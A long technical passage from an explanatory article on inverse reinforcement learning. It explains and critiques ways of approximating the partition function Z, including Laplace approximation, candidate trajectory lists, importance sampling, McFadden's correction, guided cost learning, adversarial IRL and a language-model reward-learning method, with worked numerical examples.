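Both passes require rewards that add up step by step, and they benefit from the linear form of the plain Boltzmann model. The nested version, which allows similar routes to compete mainly with each other, replaces the linear system with a nonlinear one. On a network of 42,384 bicycle links, fitting recursive logit with 14 weights took one hour, while fitting the nested version with 15 took 336 hours, according to Zimmermann and Frejinger's survey of published applications. Even for the linear version, *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* describes having to solve for the soft values during fitting as a central difficulty.

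Continuous states are a more basic obstacle, since a table can't hold a Z for every position. A learner can divide each of d dimensions into N intervals, but this gives N^d states. Ten positions for each joint of a seven-jointed robot arm make 10 million states, and adding ten speeds for each joint makes 10^14. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth when both states and actions are continuous. Randomly sampling next states may help when there are few actions, but researchers still debate how widely this works.

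The recursion also requires a model of where each action leads. A map provides this for roads. For a person pouring coffee or steering through a crowd, nobody has a table of transition probabilities, so the learner has to estimate one or work from sampled trajectories.

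## Can a few trajectories stand in for all of them?

For a robot arm with 10^14 combinations of positions and speeds, a learner can't compute Z state by state. It can instead replace the full choice set with the immediate neighbourhood of the demonstration or a short list of trajectories. This smaller set can be read as a way to estimate the full Z or as a claim that the person considered only those trajectories, and papers don't always specify which is meant.

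### The neighbourhood of the demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, treat a demonstration as a list u of continuous actions, such as the torque on each joint at each moment. Transitions are deterministic, so the actions determine the return r(u). With β = 1, the trajectory-level model is

P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(v)) dv

where the integral runs over every possible list of actions v. They approximate the return near the demonstration by its second-order expansion. Let δ = v − u, let g be the gradient of the return at u (how fast it rises in each direction), and let H be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the return curves). Then

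r(v) ≈ r(u) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

When we substitute this into the integral, the factor exp(r(u)) appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. Completing the square in what remains gives

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ = ½ (δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀ H (δ + H⁻¹g) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g

The first part is the exponent of a Gaussian if the return curves downwards in every direction, and its integral over n action values is (2π)^(n/2) / √det(−H). Taking logarithms gives the Laplace approximation:

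log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is zero or negative. Its size is the return the person would gain by moving to the top of the fitted parabola, so it penalises rewards under which a small change would have improved the demonstration. The second term favours rewards that give a steep peak, because few nearby trajectories are then almost as good. The third term doesn't depend on the reward.

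Suppose someone walks past a pillar and chooses only how far to the side to pass. The return is −(w/2) times the squared distance from an ideal line 1 m to the right of the pillar. The person passes at 1.2 m. A larger w means the person cares more about keeping to the line.

| w | First term | Second term | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.08 | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| 25 | −0.50 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
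| 100 | −2.00 | 2.30 | −0.62 |

The best fit is w = 25, for which a typical miss is 20 cm. If the person had walked exactly on the line, the first term would be zero for every w, and the likelihood would grow without limit as w increased. The approximation is exact here because the return is a parabola.

Levine and Koltun's learner never has to plan under the current reward, which is what makes exact methods slow. The main cost is a linear system, and the time to solve it grows with the cube of the trajectory's length, or only in proportion to the length if the learner also linearises the dynamics. But the features must be differentiable, and the formula breaks down when the demonstration lies in a valley, where the fitted parabola opens upwards and the integral is infinite. To avoid valleys during the search, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that curves every return downwards,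 double its weight until all demonstrations sit on peaks, and then gradually reduce the weight to zero. (Their final formula prints det H where the derivation has det(−H), which has the wrong sign when n is odd.)

### A second peak elsewhere

The value of the return at the demonstration cancels, so only its slope and curvature there matter. Levine and Koltun say this corresponds to a person who improves a trajectory locally instead of planning globally. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that isn't the best one.

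Now suppose there is an equally good path 1 m to the left of the pillar. The full Z then includes two equal peaks, so it is twice the Laplace estimate. The factor of 2 is practically the same for every w, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and doesn't matter for inference.

Leaving out the left peak matters if its size relative to the right one depends on what the learner is trying to infer. Suppose there is a puddle on the left, and the learner gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that a puddle lowers the walker's reward by 3 and that it has no effect. Under the full model, the walker passes on the right with probability 0.95 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.50 if the second is, so one walk on the right raises the posterior on the first to 0.66 and five raise it to 0.96. The Laplace learner stays at 0.50, because a puddle two metres away affects neither the slope nor the curvature of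 the reward where the person walked.

The missing peak can also change the estimate of a weight that can be inferred from the local shape. If the best line on the left costs 0.05w, and people always pass on the right and typically miss their line by 20 cm, the full model gives w ≈ 37, while the Laplace learner still gives 25. With walks on both sides, the Laplace learner would recover w from the spread around each line. It would still ignore which side each person took, but that is evidence about w only if the person chose a side.

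In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues model pedestrians with a mixture. One part captures the evidence in discrete decisions, such as going left or right, and the other captures the evidence in the natural variation of the trajectories.

Levine and Koltun tested their method on a point moving across a plane with a reward peak in the middle and four pits around it. They generated demonstrations that were either the best overall or only better than nearby trajectories. With the second type, the 2008 maximum entropy method never converged to the right behaviour, however many examples it had, while theirs did. However, the older method ran on a coarse grid, which added errors, and the simulated demonstrators optimised locally, as the new method assumes. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that older methods learn more from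 each demonstration when it is the best overall.

Their test with human demonstrations used 13-second recordings in a driving simulator. The learned rewards reproduced an aggressive driver's average speed almost exactly (158.1 against 158.2 km/h), but were less accurate for a tailgater (97.5 against 115.3 km/h).

*Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) extends the approximation to two road users who affect each other. Some earlier methods treat all road users as if one decision-maker controlled them. The options are then joint trajectories, so a pedestrian can in effect choose that the car will stop. In the paper's model, each road user chooses only their own actions and treats the other's behaviour as random. The causal model made the same correction for lotteries, and the paper reports that it leads to significantly different inferred rewards here.

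### The best trajectory in place of the average

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) reports that Kuderer and colleagues (2015) replaced the choice set's average features in the gradient with those of the single best trajectory under the current weights. The learner then solves one planning problem per update, which is much easier than computing an integral.

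Replacing the sum over all trajectories with the best one is exact in the limit of very large β, where the best trajectory has all the probability, but it ignores the noise in real demonstrations. Walkers who miss their line by 20 cm have a squared error of 0.04, while the best trajectory has an error of zero. The demonstrations therefore have more error than the model predicts at every value of the weight w, so the learner keeps lowering w towards zero, whereas the full model infers w = 25. The same happens with any feature that only measures imperfection, such as jerkiness.

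A learner that uses only the best trajectory also loses the information in how often each trajectory is chosen. Suppose a driver can take only the flat 4 km road or the hilly 3 km road, and each kilometre costs 1. If the driver takes the flat road nine times in ten, the full model infers a hill penalty of 3.2. The best-trajectory learner raises the penalty whenever the hilly road is best under its current weights and lowers it whenever the flat road is best, so it settles at 1, where the two roads tie. It would also settle at 1 if the driver took the hilly road nine times in ten, though the full model would then infer that the driver likes hills.

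Huang and colleagues object that assuming a single optimal trajectory is too strong for human driving, which is often suboptimal and often has several good solutions. Muench and colleagues describe an earlier method by Kuderer and colleagues (2013) that goes further and puts all the probability on the recorded trajectories.

### Thirty ways to drive the next five seconds

Huang and colleagues replace the full set with a fixed list. They assume that a driver imagines several candidate trajectories, predicts how each would turn out, and picks one with Boltzmann probabilities. Their data are recordings of nearly 3,000 vehicles on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. For each five-second scene, they generate the candidates in four steps:

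1. Choose a target speed, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it in steps of 1 m/s.
2. Choose a target lane: the current one or, where it exists, the one to the left or right.
3. Connect the current state to the target with smooth polynomial curves.
4. Simulate the result. Other vehicles follow their recorded motion unless the driver gets too close, in which case they brake.

This gives at most 33 candidates per scene. The features are speed, acceleration and jerk, closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and how much the driver makes others brake. Huang and colleagues compute Z by summing over this list and fit the weights with Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each weight.

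Huang and colleagues measured accuracy as the distance after five seconds between the driver's true position and the nearest of the three most probable candidates. The average over 100 drivers was 2.07 m with separate weights for each driver and 2.68 m with shared weights. A standard pair of car-following and lane-changing rules had an error of 4.50 m, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 m.

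This comparison favours the learned rewards because the two baselines produced one trajectory each, while the learned models were scored on the best of three. Candidates that differ by 1 m/s in target speed end 2.5 m apart, so three neighbouring candidates cover much of the plausible range. The advantage of separate weights is also uncertain. Each driver's record lasted 50 to 70 seconds and supplied 50 five-second pieces, so the pieces must overlap. Huang and colleagues picked 35 at random for fitting and tested on the other 15, so most test pieces shared several seconds with a piece used for fitting.

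When the other vehicles followed their recorded motion without reacting, the model fitted the training data slightly better, but its test error rose from 2.07 to 2.15 m with separate weights and from 2.68 to 3.17 m with shared ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that the partition function Z was biased. Without reactions, some lane changes end in simulated crashes, and the fixed weight of −10 on collisions nearly removes these lane changes from the sum, although real drivers could have made them because others would have braked.

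### Does the demonstration belong on the list?

Recorded driving never exactly matches a generated candidate. Huang and colleagues divide the exponential of the demonstration's return by a sum that leaves out the demonstration, so the result can exceed 1.

Suppose a demonstration has a discomfort of 1, the only two candidates have 3 and 4, and the return is −w times the discomfort. If the partition function omits the demonstration, the formula gives it a "probability" of 5.4 at w = 1. The gradient of the log-likelihood never falls below 2, so the learner keeps raising w unless something else stops it. If the partition function includes the demonstration, the demonstration's probability is 0.84 at w = 1 and approaches 1 as w grows, so the gradient approaches zero. Huang and colleagues subtract 0.01 times the squared weights from the objective to prevent overfitting. Here, that penalty would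 stop w at about 100 without the demonstration and at about 2 with it. Including the demonstration hardly matters if its features lie well inside the range of thirty candidates.

Including the demonstration in Z makes the formula a proper probability, but it doesn't make up for bad candidates. If all the candidates are far worse than the demonstration under every reward the learner considers, Z almost equals the demonstration's own exponential term. The demonstration's probability is then close to 1 whatever the reward, so the learner learns almost nothing, as if the person had had no choice. If the candidates are much worse only under some rewards, the learner favors those rewards, whether or not the person considered better alternatives.

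Adding the demonstration also makes it the only human-produced trajectory on the list. Human driving is full of small irregular movements and the polynomial candidates are smooth, so the learned reward could wrongly favour jerky motion. Zimmermann and Frejinger found a similar effect with simulated travellers: the travel-time coefficient had the wrong sign when some routes were listed only if somebody had taken them. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing each recording with a polynomial that has the same start and end, but this discards the information in the driver's movements in between. Another solution is to treat the nearest candidate as the one the driver chose, which keeps the probabilities proper but rounds the driver's behaviour to the grid.

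### One alternative at a time

A learner can also build its list as it goes. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) starts with a single demonstration and weights near zero. It uses costs, which are negative rewards, and includes the demonstration in Z. In each round, a planner computes the best trajectory under the current weights and adds it to the list. The learner then looks for a change in the weights that makes the demonstration more probable relative to the list. It accepts the change only if the planner's next trajectory is closer to the demonstration, either in its features or in its cost under the new weights. Otherwise, it tries a smaller change.

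They describe their method as weighting each trajectory individually, so that trajectories far from optimal count for less. Trajectory i has the weight

γᵢ = exp(−w·(Φᵢ − Φ*))

where w is the current list of cost weights, Φᵢ is the trajectory's list of features and Φ* is the demonstration's. The new exponential is γᵢ times exp(−Δw·(Φᵢ − Φ*)), where Δw is the change in the weights. Multiplying the two gives the ordinary Boltzmann term for the new weights w + Δw, so this weighting is the Boltzmann formula written in two factors. It doesn't correct for how the trajectories were chosen, as the importance weights of sampling methods do.

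Mehrdad and colleagues choose the alternatives differently. They keep only the most recent trajectories, and just one in their experiments, because trajectories far from optimal contribute almost nothing to Z. The learner therefore compares the demonstration with what the current weights would produce. With full-length trajectories, the initial direction of the update before regularisation is the same as with the best-trajectory approximation, and only its size differs.

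All the demonstrations were simulated. Mehrdad and colleagues chose a set of weights, computed the best trajectory, and gave it as the demonstration to their method and two older ones, which start from 20 noisy variations of it. The tasks were to move a point around obstacles and a simulated seven-jointed arm around four boxes. The table compares the true cost of the trajectory each learned reward produced with the cost of the best trajectory.

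| Task | New method | Iterative scaling | Path integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, one obstacle | 1.01 | 1.02 | 3.58 |
| Point, four obstacles | 1.19 | missed the goal | missed the goal |
| Point, five obstacles | 1.13 | 1.16 | missed the goal |
| Arm, same task | 1.14 | 1.18 | missed the goal |
| Arm, boxes and goal moved | 2.00 | 2.16 | missed the goal |

On the arm, the new method used 14 trajectories and took 22 seconds, compared with 55 trajectories and 51 seconds for iterative scaling. But it did not recover the true reward. With the boxes and the goal in new positions, its trajectory had twice the cost of the best one. It also avoided the boxes, which is good behaviour for a robot, but the trajectory that was best under the true weights hit them.

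The experiments also don't show that one alternative is enough to estimate Z. With four obstacles, the method failed completely when the researchers removed the acceptance check, the regularisation and a step that also compares shortened versions of the trajectories. Adding back only the shortened trajectories got some attempts to the goal, but the best results required all three. The acceptance check compares the planner's output with the demonstration and doesn't involve Z. Since the demonstrators were perfectly optimal, the experiments don't show how well the method works with noisy human demonstrations, where the best-trajectory approximation is inaccurate.

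Wang et al. (2024) also refine their comparison sets repeatedly in *EscIRL*. They report outperforming earlier methods for predicting traffic by an average of 41.3 percent across two driving datasets.

### An estimate of Z or a claim about the person?

How a method builds its set often shows whether the set can represent the person's actual options or is only a computational device. A person's options can't depend on the learner's current guess about their reward. The single alternative in the 2025 method changes with every update, so it can only be a computational device. The same is true of the best trajectory under the current weights.

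The Laplace neighbourhood depends on what the person did, not on the current guess, so two people who pass the same pillar on opposite sides get different neighbourhoods. As a claim about people, this makes sense only if each had settled on a side before making the choice the model describes. Levine and Koltun endorse that reading when they present local optimisation as an assumption about the demonstrator. Under that assumption, leaving out the second peak is not an error.

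Huang and colleagues' list of candidate trajectories depends only on the scene, so it can be read as an estimate of the partition function or as a claim about which trajectories drivers consider. They use both readings. They justify the list by what drivers imagine, but they also call it an approximation of the partition function and name its limited coverage of manoeuvres as a weakness. If the list is an estimate, the inferred weights should settle as the researcher adds candidates, and if they never do, the list is too short. If it is a claim about drivers, adding trajectories they never consider should make predictions worse, and a recorded trajectory far from every candidate is evidence against the claim.

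The reading also determines where the learned reward is safe to use. If the weights were fitted using only thirty smooth candidates, a planner that searches all trajectories may find one that isn't smooth and scores well only because the candidates included nothing like it. Huang and colleagues use their weights only to score candidates from the same generator, and they say it is unclear whether the weights would work as a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

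## How do sampling and learned policies estimate the sum?

Huang and colleagues gave every candidate trajectory the same weight in the sum, so their result depends on which trajectories the generator produces. A learner that draws trajectories at random can correct for this if it knows the probability of each draw. It gives more weight to trajectories it was less likely to draw, and the weighted average estimates Z for the whole choice set.

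### Weighting each draw

Let q(c) be the probability that the learner draws trajectory c. This q is the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term of the partition function by q(c) changes nothing (β is 1 in this section):

Z = Σ exp(r(c)) = Σ q(c) × [exp(r(c)) / q(c)]

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. In importance sampling, the learner draws M trajectories from q, gives each the weight w = exp(r(c)) / q(c), and averages the weights.

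In the drive to work, the exponentials of the three routes under hypothesis 1 are 0.0183, 0.0498 and 0.0025. If the learner draws each route with probability 1/3, each weight is three times the route's exponential, and the mean weight over many draws approaches 0.0706, which is Z. Any other q gives the same long-run mean, as long as every route can be drawn.

The weights also give an estimate of the gradient. The model's expected features are approximately Σ w φ(c) / Σ w over the draws, and the learner subtracts them from the demonstration's features as before.

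Proposals differ in how much their weights vary between draws. If q(c) is exp(r(c)) / Z, every weight equals Z and a single draw gives the exact answer. The best proposal is therefore the Boltzmann distribution, but the learner can't compute its probabilities without already knowing Z, and the distribution changes with every update of the reward.

### A few draws can carry all the weight

Suppose each step of a task offers one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and the learner proposes trajectories by picking actions at random. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

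ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size of M draws equals M when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. For trajectories of 20 steps, 1,000 random draws are equivalent to about 21 draws from the ideal proposal, and each further step cuts that number by about a sixth.

With 100 steps, trajectories drawn from the Boltzmann distribution take the better action 73 times on average, but 1,000 random draws usually include no trajectory that takes it more than 66 times. In most runs the learner would estimate Z at less than a fifth of its true value, a problem statisticians call weight collapse.

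The effective sample size can't detect a region that the proposal never samples. In the example of the pillar with equally good lines on the left and right, a proposal that matches the Boltzmann distribution on the right and never goes left gives every draw the same weight. The ESS is then at its maximum, but the estimate of Z is half the true value.

### The logarithm adds a bias

The mean of the weights equals Z on average, but the log-likelihood of a demonstration contains log Z, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average.

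If a choice set has two trajectories with exponentials 1 and exp(2), Z is 8.39 and log Z is 2.13. A learner that draws one of them at random estimates Z as 2 or 14.78, with logarithms 0.69 and 2.69. The average log estimate is 1.69, so the learner overstates the demonstration's log-likelihood by 0.43 on average, or a factor of 1.5 in probability. With ten draws, the average log estimate rises to 2.10.

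A constant bias would do no harm, but this one grows with the difference between the returns. Call that difference g, and suppose a person picks the better trajectory 60 percent of the time. The correct inference is g = ln 1.5, or 0.41. With one random draw per demonstration, the average estimate of log Z is ln 2 + g/2, so the average log-likelihood comes out as

0.6g − (ln 2 + g/2) = 0.1g − ln 2

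This keeps rising as g increases, so a learner that maximises it infers from a 60 percent preference that the better trajectory is infinitely better.

### McFadden's correction

Economists met the same problem with long lists of alternatives. In 1978 Daniel McFadden, who was modelling how people choose where to live, showed how to fit a Boltzmann model using only a sample of the options. Let B be a sampled set that always includes the option the person chose. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person chose c, given that the sample turned out to be B, is

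P(c | B) = exp(r(c)) π(B | c) / Σ exp(r(c′)) π(B | c′), summed over the options c′ in B

Here π(B | c) is the probability of sampling B if the person chose c. The full Z divides every term in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. As the number of recorded choices grows, the inferred reward converges to the true one, even if each B is small.

If the learner draws alternatives from q with replacement and then adds the demonstration, π(B | c) is proportional to n(c) / q(c), where n(c) is the number of times c appears in B. McFadden's formula therefore uses importance weights and treats the demonstration as one more draw. This removes the problem in the 60 percent example. When the random draw repeats the demonstration, P(c | B) is 1 and the learner learns nothing. When the draw is the other trajectory, B contains both trajectories, and the average log-likelihood peaks at g = 0.41.

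Bayes' rule holds for any model of choice, but the cancellation requires independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the LESS model, the probability of a trajectory also depends on how many similar trajectories the full choice set contains, and under the nested logit model it depends on the soft value of a whole nest. A sample doesn't provide either quantity, so the learner would have to estimate them separately.

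The correction also explains why Zimmermann and Frejinger found the wrong sign with short lists of routes. When a slow route is on the list only because the traveller took it, π(B | c) is zero for every other route c. The trip then has probability 1 under any reward, so it provides no evidence about the reward.

For trajectories, the practical difficulty is that the proposal may almost never produce what the person did. The demonstration's weight, 1 / q, is then so large that P(c | B) is close to 1 under every reward, and the learner needs very many demonstrations to learn anything.

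### Sampling without a model of the transitions

Boularias, Kober and Peters brought importance sampling to reward inference in 2011 with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their method finds the trajectory distribution closest to a reference distribution among those that match the demonstrator's average features. The solution is the reference probability times exp(return), divided by Z, so the reference distribution is a base measure. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) describes the method's proposal distribution as uniform and reports that a related method by Kalakrishnan and colleagues sampled near the demonstrations.

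The attraction for robotics is that a learner can do without the transition probabilities, which the exact recursion requires. Suppose it generates trajectories by running a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, in the real environment. The probability of a trajectory under the 2008 model contains the product of its transition probabilities, and so does the probability that the policy produces it. Dividing one by the other leaves

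w = exp(return) / Π π(a | s)

with the product over the steps. The learner needs only the rewards and its own action probabilities, and the environment supplies the rest.

When transitions are random, however, this average converges to the partition function of the 2008 approximation. For the earlier gamble, which has a 1 percent chance of a prize worth 10, Z is 370. A policy that gambles half the time wins once in 200 attempts on average, and the winning trajectory has a weight of about 44,000. In 61 percent of samples of 100 trajectories, none wins and the estimate is about 150. Because the transition probabilities cancel, the learner doesn't have to model them, but the estimate still has the optimism of the 2008 formula and becomes very noisy when high-reward outcomes are rare.

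### Guided cost learning

A fixed proposal is good for at most one reward, whereas the learner's reward keeps changing. Finn, Levine and Abbeel therefore trained the proposal along with the reward. Their learner represents the reward as a neural network and repeats a loop:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller on the robot and add the resulting trajectories to a pool of all those collected so far.
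3. Adjust the reward along the weighted gradient, using the demonstrations and the pool.
4. Improve the controller slightly under the new reward, and return to step 2.

The controller's objective in step 4 is the expected return plus the entropy of its trajectories. The distribution that maximises this objective is proportional to exp(return), so the controller moves towards the ideal proposal for the current reward. Earlier methods solved the whole planning problem for each candidate reward. This method updates the reward after every small improvement of the controller, which made it practical on a physical robot.

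The pool contains trajectories from many versions of the controller, so the learner weights each one by 1/q, where q is the average of the versions' densities for that trajectory. Finn and colleagues show that leaving out these weights, as some earlier work did, makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge to the correct value as samples are added. In the 60 percent example, suppose the controller already follows the Boltzmann distribution for the current reward. Multiplying by exp(r) without dividing by q counts the reward twice, as if the model were proportional to exp(2r). The learner then matches the demonstrations at g = 0.20, half the true value.

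With small batches, Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories, because otherwise the objective "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice". The same thing happens when a candidate list leaves out the demonstration. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, a follow-up by Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), adds that the estimate has very high variance if q misses trajectories with a high exponentiated return. Demonstrations are such trajectories because the learner has been raising their return.

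Adding the demonstrations requires a density for them, which nobody has, since a person's motions don't come with probabilities. Guided cost learning fits a single Gaussian to them. The follow-up suggests the learner's current model instead. With half the sample from each source, the weight becomes

w = exp(r(c)) / [½ exp(r(c)) / Z + ½ q(c)]

which can never exceed 2Z, however small q is. The follow-up calls the resulting estimate of Z unbiased whatever the sampler does. That is true only if the assumed density of the demonstrations is right, and an unbiased Z still gives a biased log Z.

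Finn, Levine and Abbeel report that their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated benchmarks and on two manipulation tasks that a real robot learned from human demonstrations, one of which was placing a dish gently in a rack. The method returns the trained controller along with the reward, and they note that in complex tasks the controller can be useful even when a few demonstrations are not enough to learn a good reward. The robot's success with the dish is therefore weaker evidence that the method estimates Z well than that the whole procedure works.

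### Z as a number inside a classifier

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. If real samples have density p and generated ones density q, the best possible discriminator outputs p / (p + q).

Finn and colleagues substitute the Boltzmann model for p:

D(c) = [exp(r(c)) / Z] / [exp(r(c)) / Z + q(c)]

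The discriminator's log odds are then r(c) − log Z − log q(c). The learner knows q because it trained the generator, so only the reward and the constant log Z are unknown. The learner can therefore estimate Z as part of an ordinary classification problem, telling human trajectories from its own.

In the 60 percent example, the generator picks each trajectory half the time, and the person picks the better one 60 percent of the time. The best classifier has log odds of ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, for the better trajectory and ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, for the other. The difference, 0.41, is g. Setting the return of the worse trajectory to zero gives log Z = 0.92, which matches the direct sum, ln(1 + exp(0.41)) = ln 2.5.

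Finn and colleagues prove that the Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate from the half-and-half mixture. They also prove that, with this Z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward is the one guided cost learning uses, and that the generator's loss is, up to a constant, minus the sum of the expected return and the entropy. Guided cost learning is therefore a GAN whose discriminator has this form.

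Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from the same year, uses an unrestricted discriminator that doesn't include q. Its output mixes the reward with the generator's density, so the learner recovers only a policy. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) made the reward recoverable again. It applies the classifier to single state-action pairs, with π(a | s) in place of q(c), because classifying whole trajectories made the estimates too noisy. At the optimum, the network's output for a pair is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, which equals Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V are soft values. The soft value of each state, contained in the network's output, replaces the single Z. To separate the reward from this value, the method splits the output into a reward and a potential-shaping term.

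### Dropping the weights on purpose

A learner that has to respond while it watches can't collect a large batch first. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study cases such as a target that tries to infer what a radar chasing it wants. The logarithm is the obstacle, since the log of an average doesn't split into one term per demonstration. They replace it using an inequality:

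log(mean of w) ≤ mean of log w + constant

The constant depends on the largest and smallest possible weights, so costs must be bounded and the sampling density must never reach zero. The proposal is fixed during an update, and log w is the return minus log q, so only the average return of the samples depends on the reward. For each demonstration, the learner draws one trajectory and raises the demonstration's return relative to the drawn trajectory's.

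This is an upper bound on the usual loss, but only because of the constant. In the example with exponentials 1 and exp(2), the mean of log w is 1.69 and the constant is 0.87, so the bound is 2.56 against a true value of 2.13. The constant has no effect on which reward minimises the loss, so the learner is in effect minimising the biased one-draw objective, which has no finite optimum for a fixed proposal. The procedure makes sense because the proposal changes during training. If the policy follows the Boltzmann distribution for the current reward, all the weights are equal and the unweighted gradient is exact, so the accuracy depends entirely on how closely the inner policy tracks that distribution as the reward changes.

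Ghanem and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks, using one demonstration per task from a trained program, and ran every experiment with 12 random seeds. The scores below are average rewards during training, scaled so that the demonstrator scores 1.

| Task | Guided cost learning (weighted) | ML-IRL (unweighted) | Recursive method (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
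| MountainCar | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.23 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

ML-IRL, an earlier method, also compares unweighted averages. On all four tasks, its scores differ from guided cost learning's by less than the spread between runs, so leaving out the weights seems to have made little difference here. The recursive method's advantage probably comes instead from updating after every observation, with a step size that adapts to the curvature of the loss. The scores are also averaged over all training episodes, which favors fast learning more than a good final reward. On Hopper, another imitation method, SQIL, scored 0.799 to the recursive method's 0.803.

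In the radar task, over five runs, the recursive method achieved a true reward of 925, compared with 423 for guided cost learning and 197 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The networks were small, with two layers of 16 units in the control tasks and one layer of 128 units in the radar task. The computation for each update grows with the square of the number of parameters, so larger networks would need approximations, which Ghanem and colleagues leave to future work.

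### Estimating Z for a language model

When a language model writes out a solution to a mathematics problem, the solution is a trajectory. Each action is a token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the text so far. Transitions are deterministic because each action just adds its token to the text, so the optimism about luck can't arise. The choice set contains every possible text, which rules out the exact recursion.

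Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, learn a reward for each token from solutions by a stronger model. The demonstrator is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 programming problems. The learner starts from a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen3-4B, and each round has four steps:

1. The small model writes four answers to each problem, and a checker marks them right or wrong.
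2. Correct answers join the demonstrations. Each wrong answer gets the weight exp(return) / π(answer), where π(answer) is the product of the small model's token probabilities.
3. The reward model raises the average reward per token of the demonstrations and lowers that of the wrong answers, in proportion to their weights.
4. The small model trains on a mixture of the checker's verdict and the learned reward.

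This is the guided cost learning loop, with several changes that move it away from estimating Z. The weights use the total reward of an answer, while the update uses the average per token, so the update isn't the gradient of log Z. Removing correct answers from the samples also removes the best options from the sum, so raising their reward is no longer penalised. Wu and colleagues removed them to stabilise training, which makes the method closer to a classifier of right and wrong solutions.

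Weight collapse is also likely, because answers can run to 3,000 tokens and an answer's log probability is the sum over all its tokens. If two answers have equal returns and log probabilities of −200 and −220, the less probable one gets about 485 million times the weight. Wu and colleagues compute the weights as logarithms, which prevents numerical overflow but doesn't make the weights more even. They also normalise over batches that mix answers to different problems, although each problem has its own choice set and therefore its own Z.

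The table compares the average percentage of problems solved with that of the same training on the checker's verdict alone.

| Model and test | Verdict alone | With the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics, most probable tokens | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics, 16 random answers | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, most probable tokens | 38.4 | 41.6 |
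| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, 16 random answers | 37.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 35.5 | 39.8 |

The learned reward helps in every row, and most in programming. For the smaller model's mathematics, the paper's text reports a gain of 2.8 points, but its results show 1.8. Of those 1.8 points, 1.3 come from the 2024 AIME competition, where the model solved three of 30 problems instead of one, raising its score from 3.3 to 10 percent. With 16 randomly sampled answers per problem, which is a steadier measure, the gains in mathematics are 0.7 and 1.2 points.

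Two of the paper's ablations bear on Z. Using importance weights gave better results than training the policy for more steps between reward updates. When correct answers were no longer added to the demonstrations, the mathematics average fell from 33.5 back to 31.7, the score without a learned reward, though the same two AIME problems again account for most of the drop. The evidence supports the recipe as a way to train small models, but it is less informative about whether the weighted sum is close to the partition function, which nobody measured.

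### What the policy never visits

A trajectory that neither the policy nor the demonstrator ever produces adds nothing to the estimate of Z, whatever its return, so it is in effect excluded from the choice set. In the drive to work, if the policy never takes the hill road, the learner's choice set is {d, f}, and the learner learns nothing about hills.

A trained policy has an advantage over a fixed list here because training leads it to the alternatives that the current reward overrates, which matter most to the sum. Under hypothesis 1 the hill road has the highest return, so a policy trained on that reward will tend to find it. Once the sample includes that road, the gradient lowers the reward for hills because the driver's trips don't use it.

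The search can fail if the good alternative is hard to reach or the policy can represent only one kind of trajectory. Guided cost learning uses Gaussian distributions over trajectories, and a Gaussian centred to the right of the pillar puts little probability on the left. Reusing old samples helps only if an earlier version of the policy went left. More flexible policies can also miss alternatives. Finn and colleagues describe the generator's objective as mode-seeking, meaning that a policy that can't match the whole Boltzmann distribution concentrates on some of its peaks and leaves others out. They note that the learned model may then wrongly assign a high reward to a peak the sampler can't find, since training doesn't lower the reward there. A stronger planner that later uses this reward might go straight to that peak.

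In Wu and colleagues' language-model experiments, the policy narrowed quickly. The entropy of the small model's choices fell from about 0.80 to 0.11 within two passes through the data, and to 0.03 with a rival method that rewards the model's own confidence. As a policy narrows, its samples provide less information about the options it has stopped producing. This shrinking choice set depends on details such as the learning rate and is not stated in the model's assumptions, as a list written by a designer would be.

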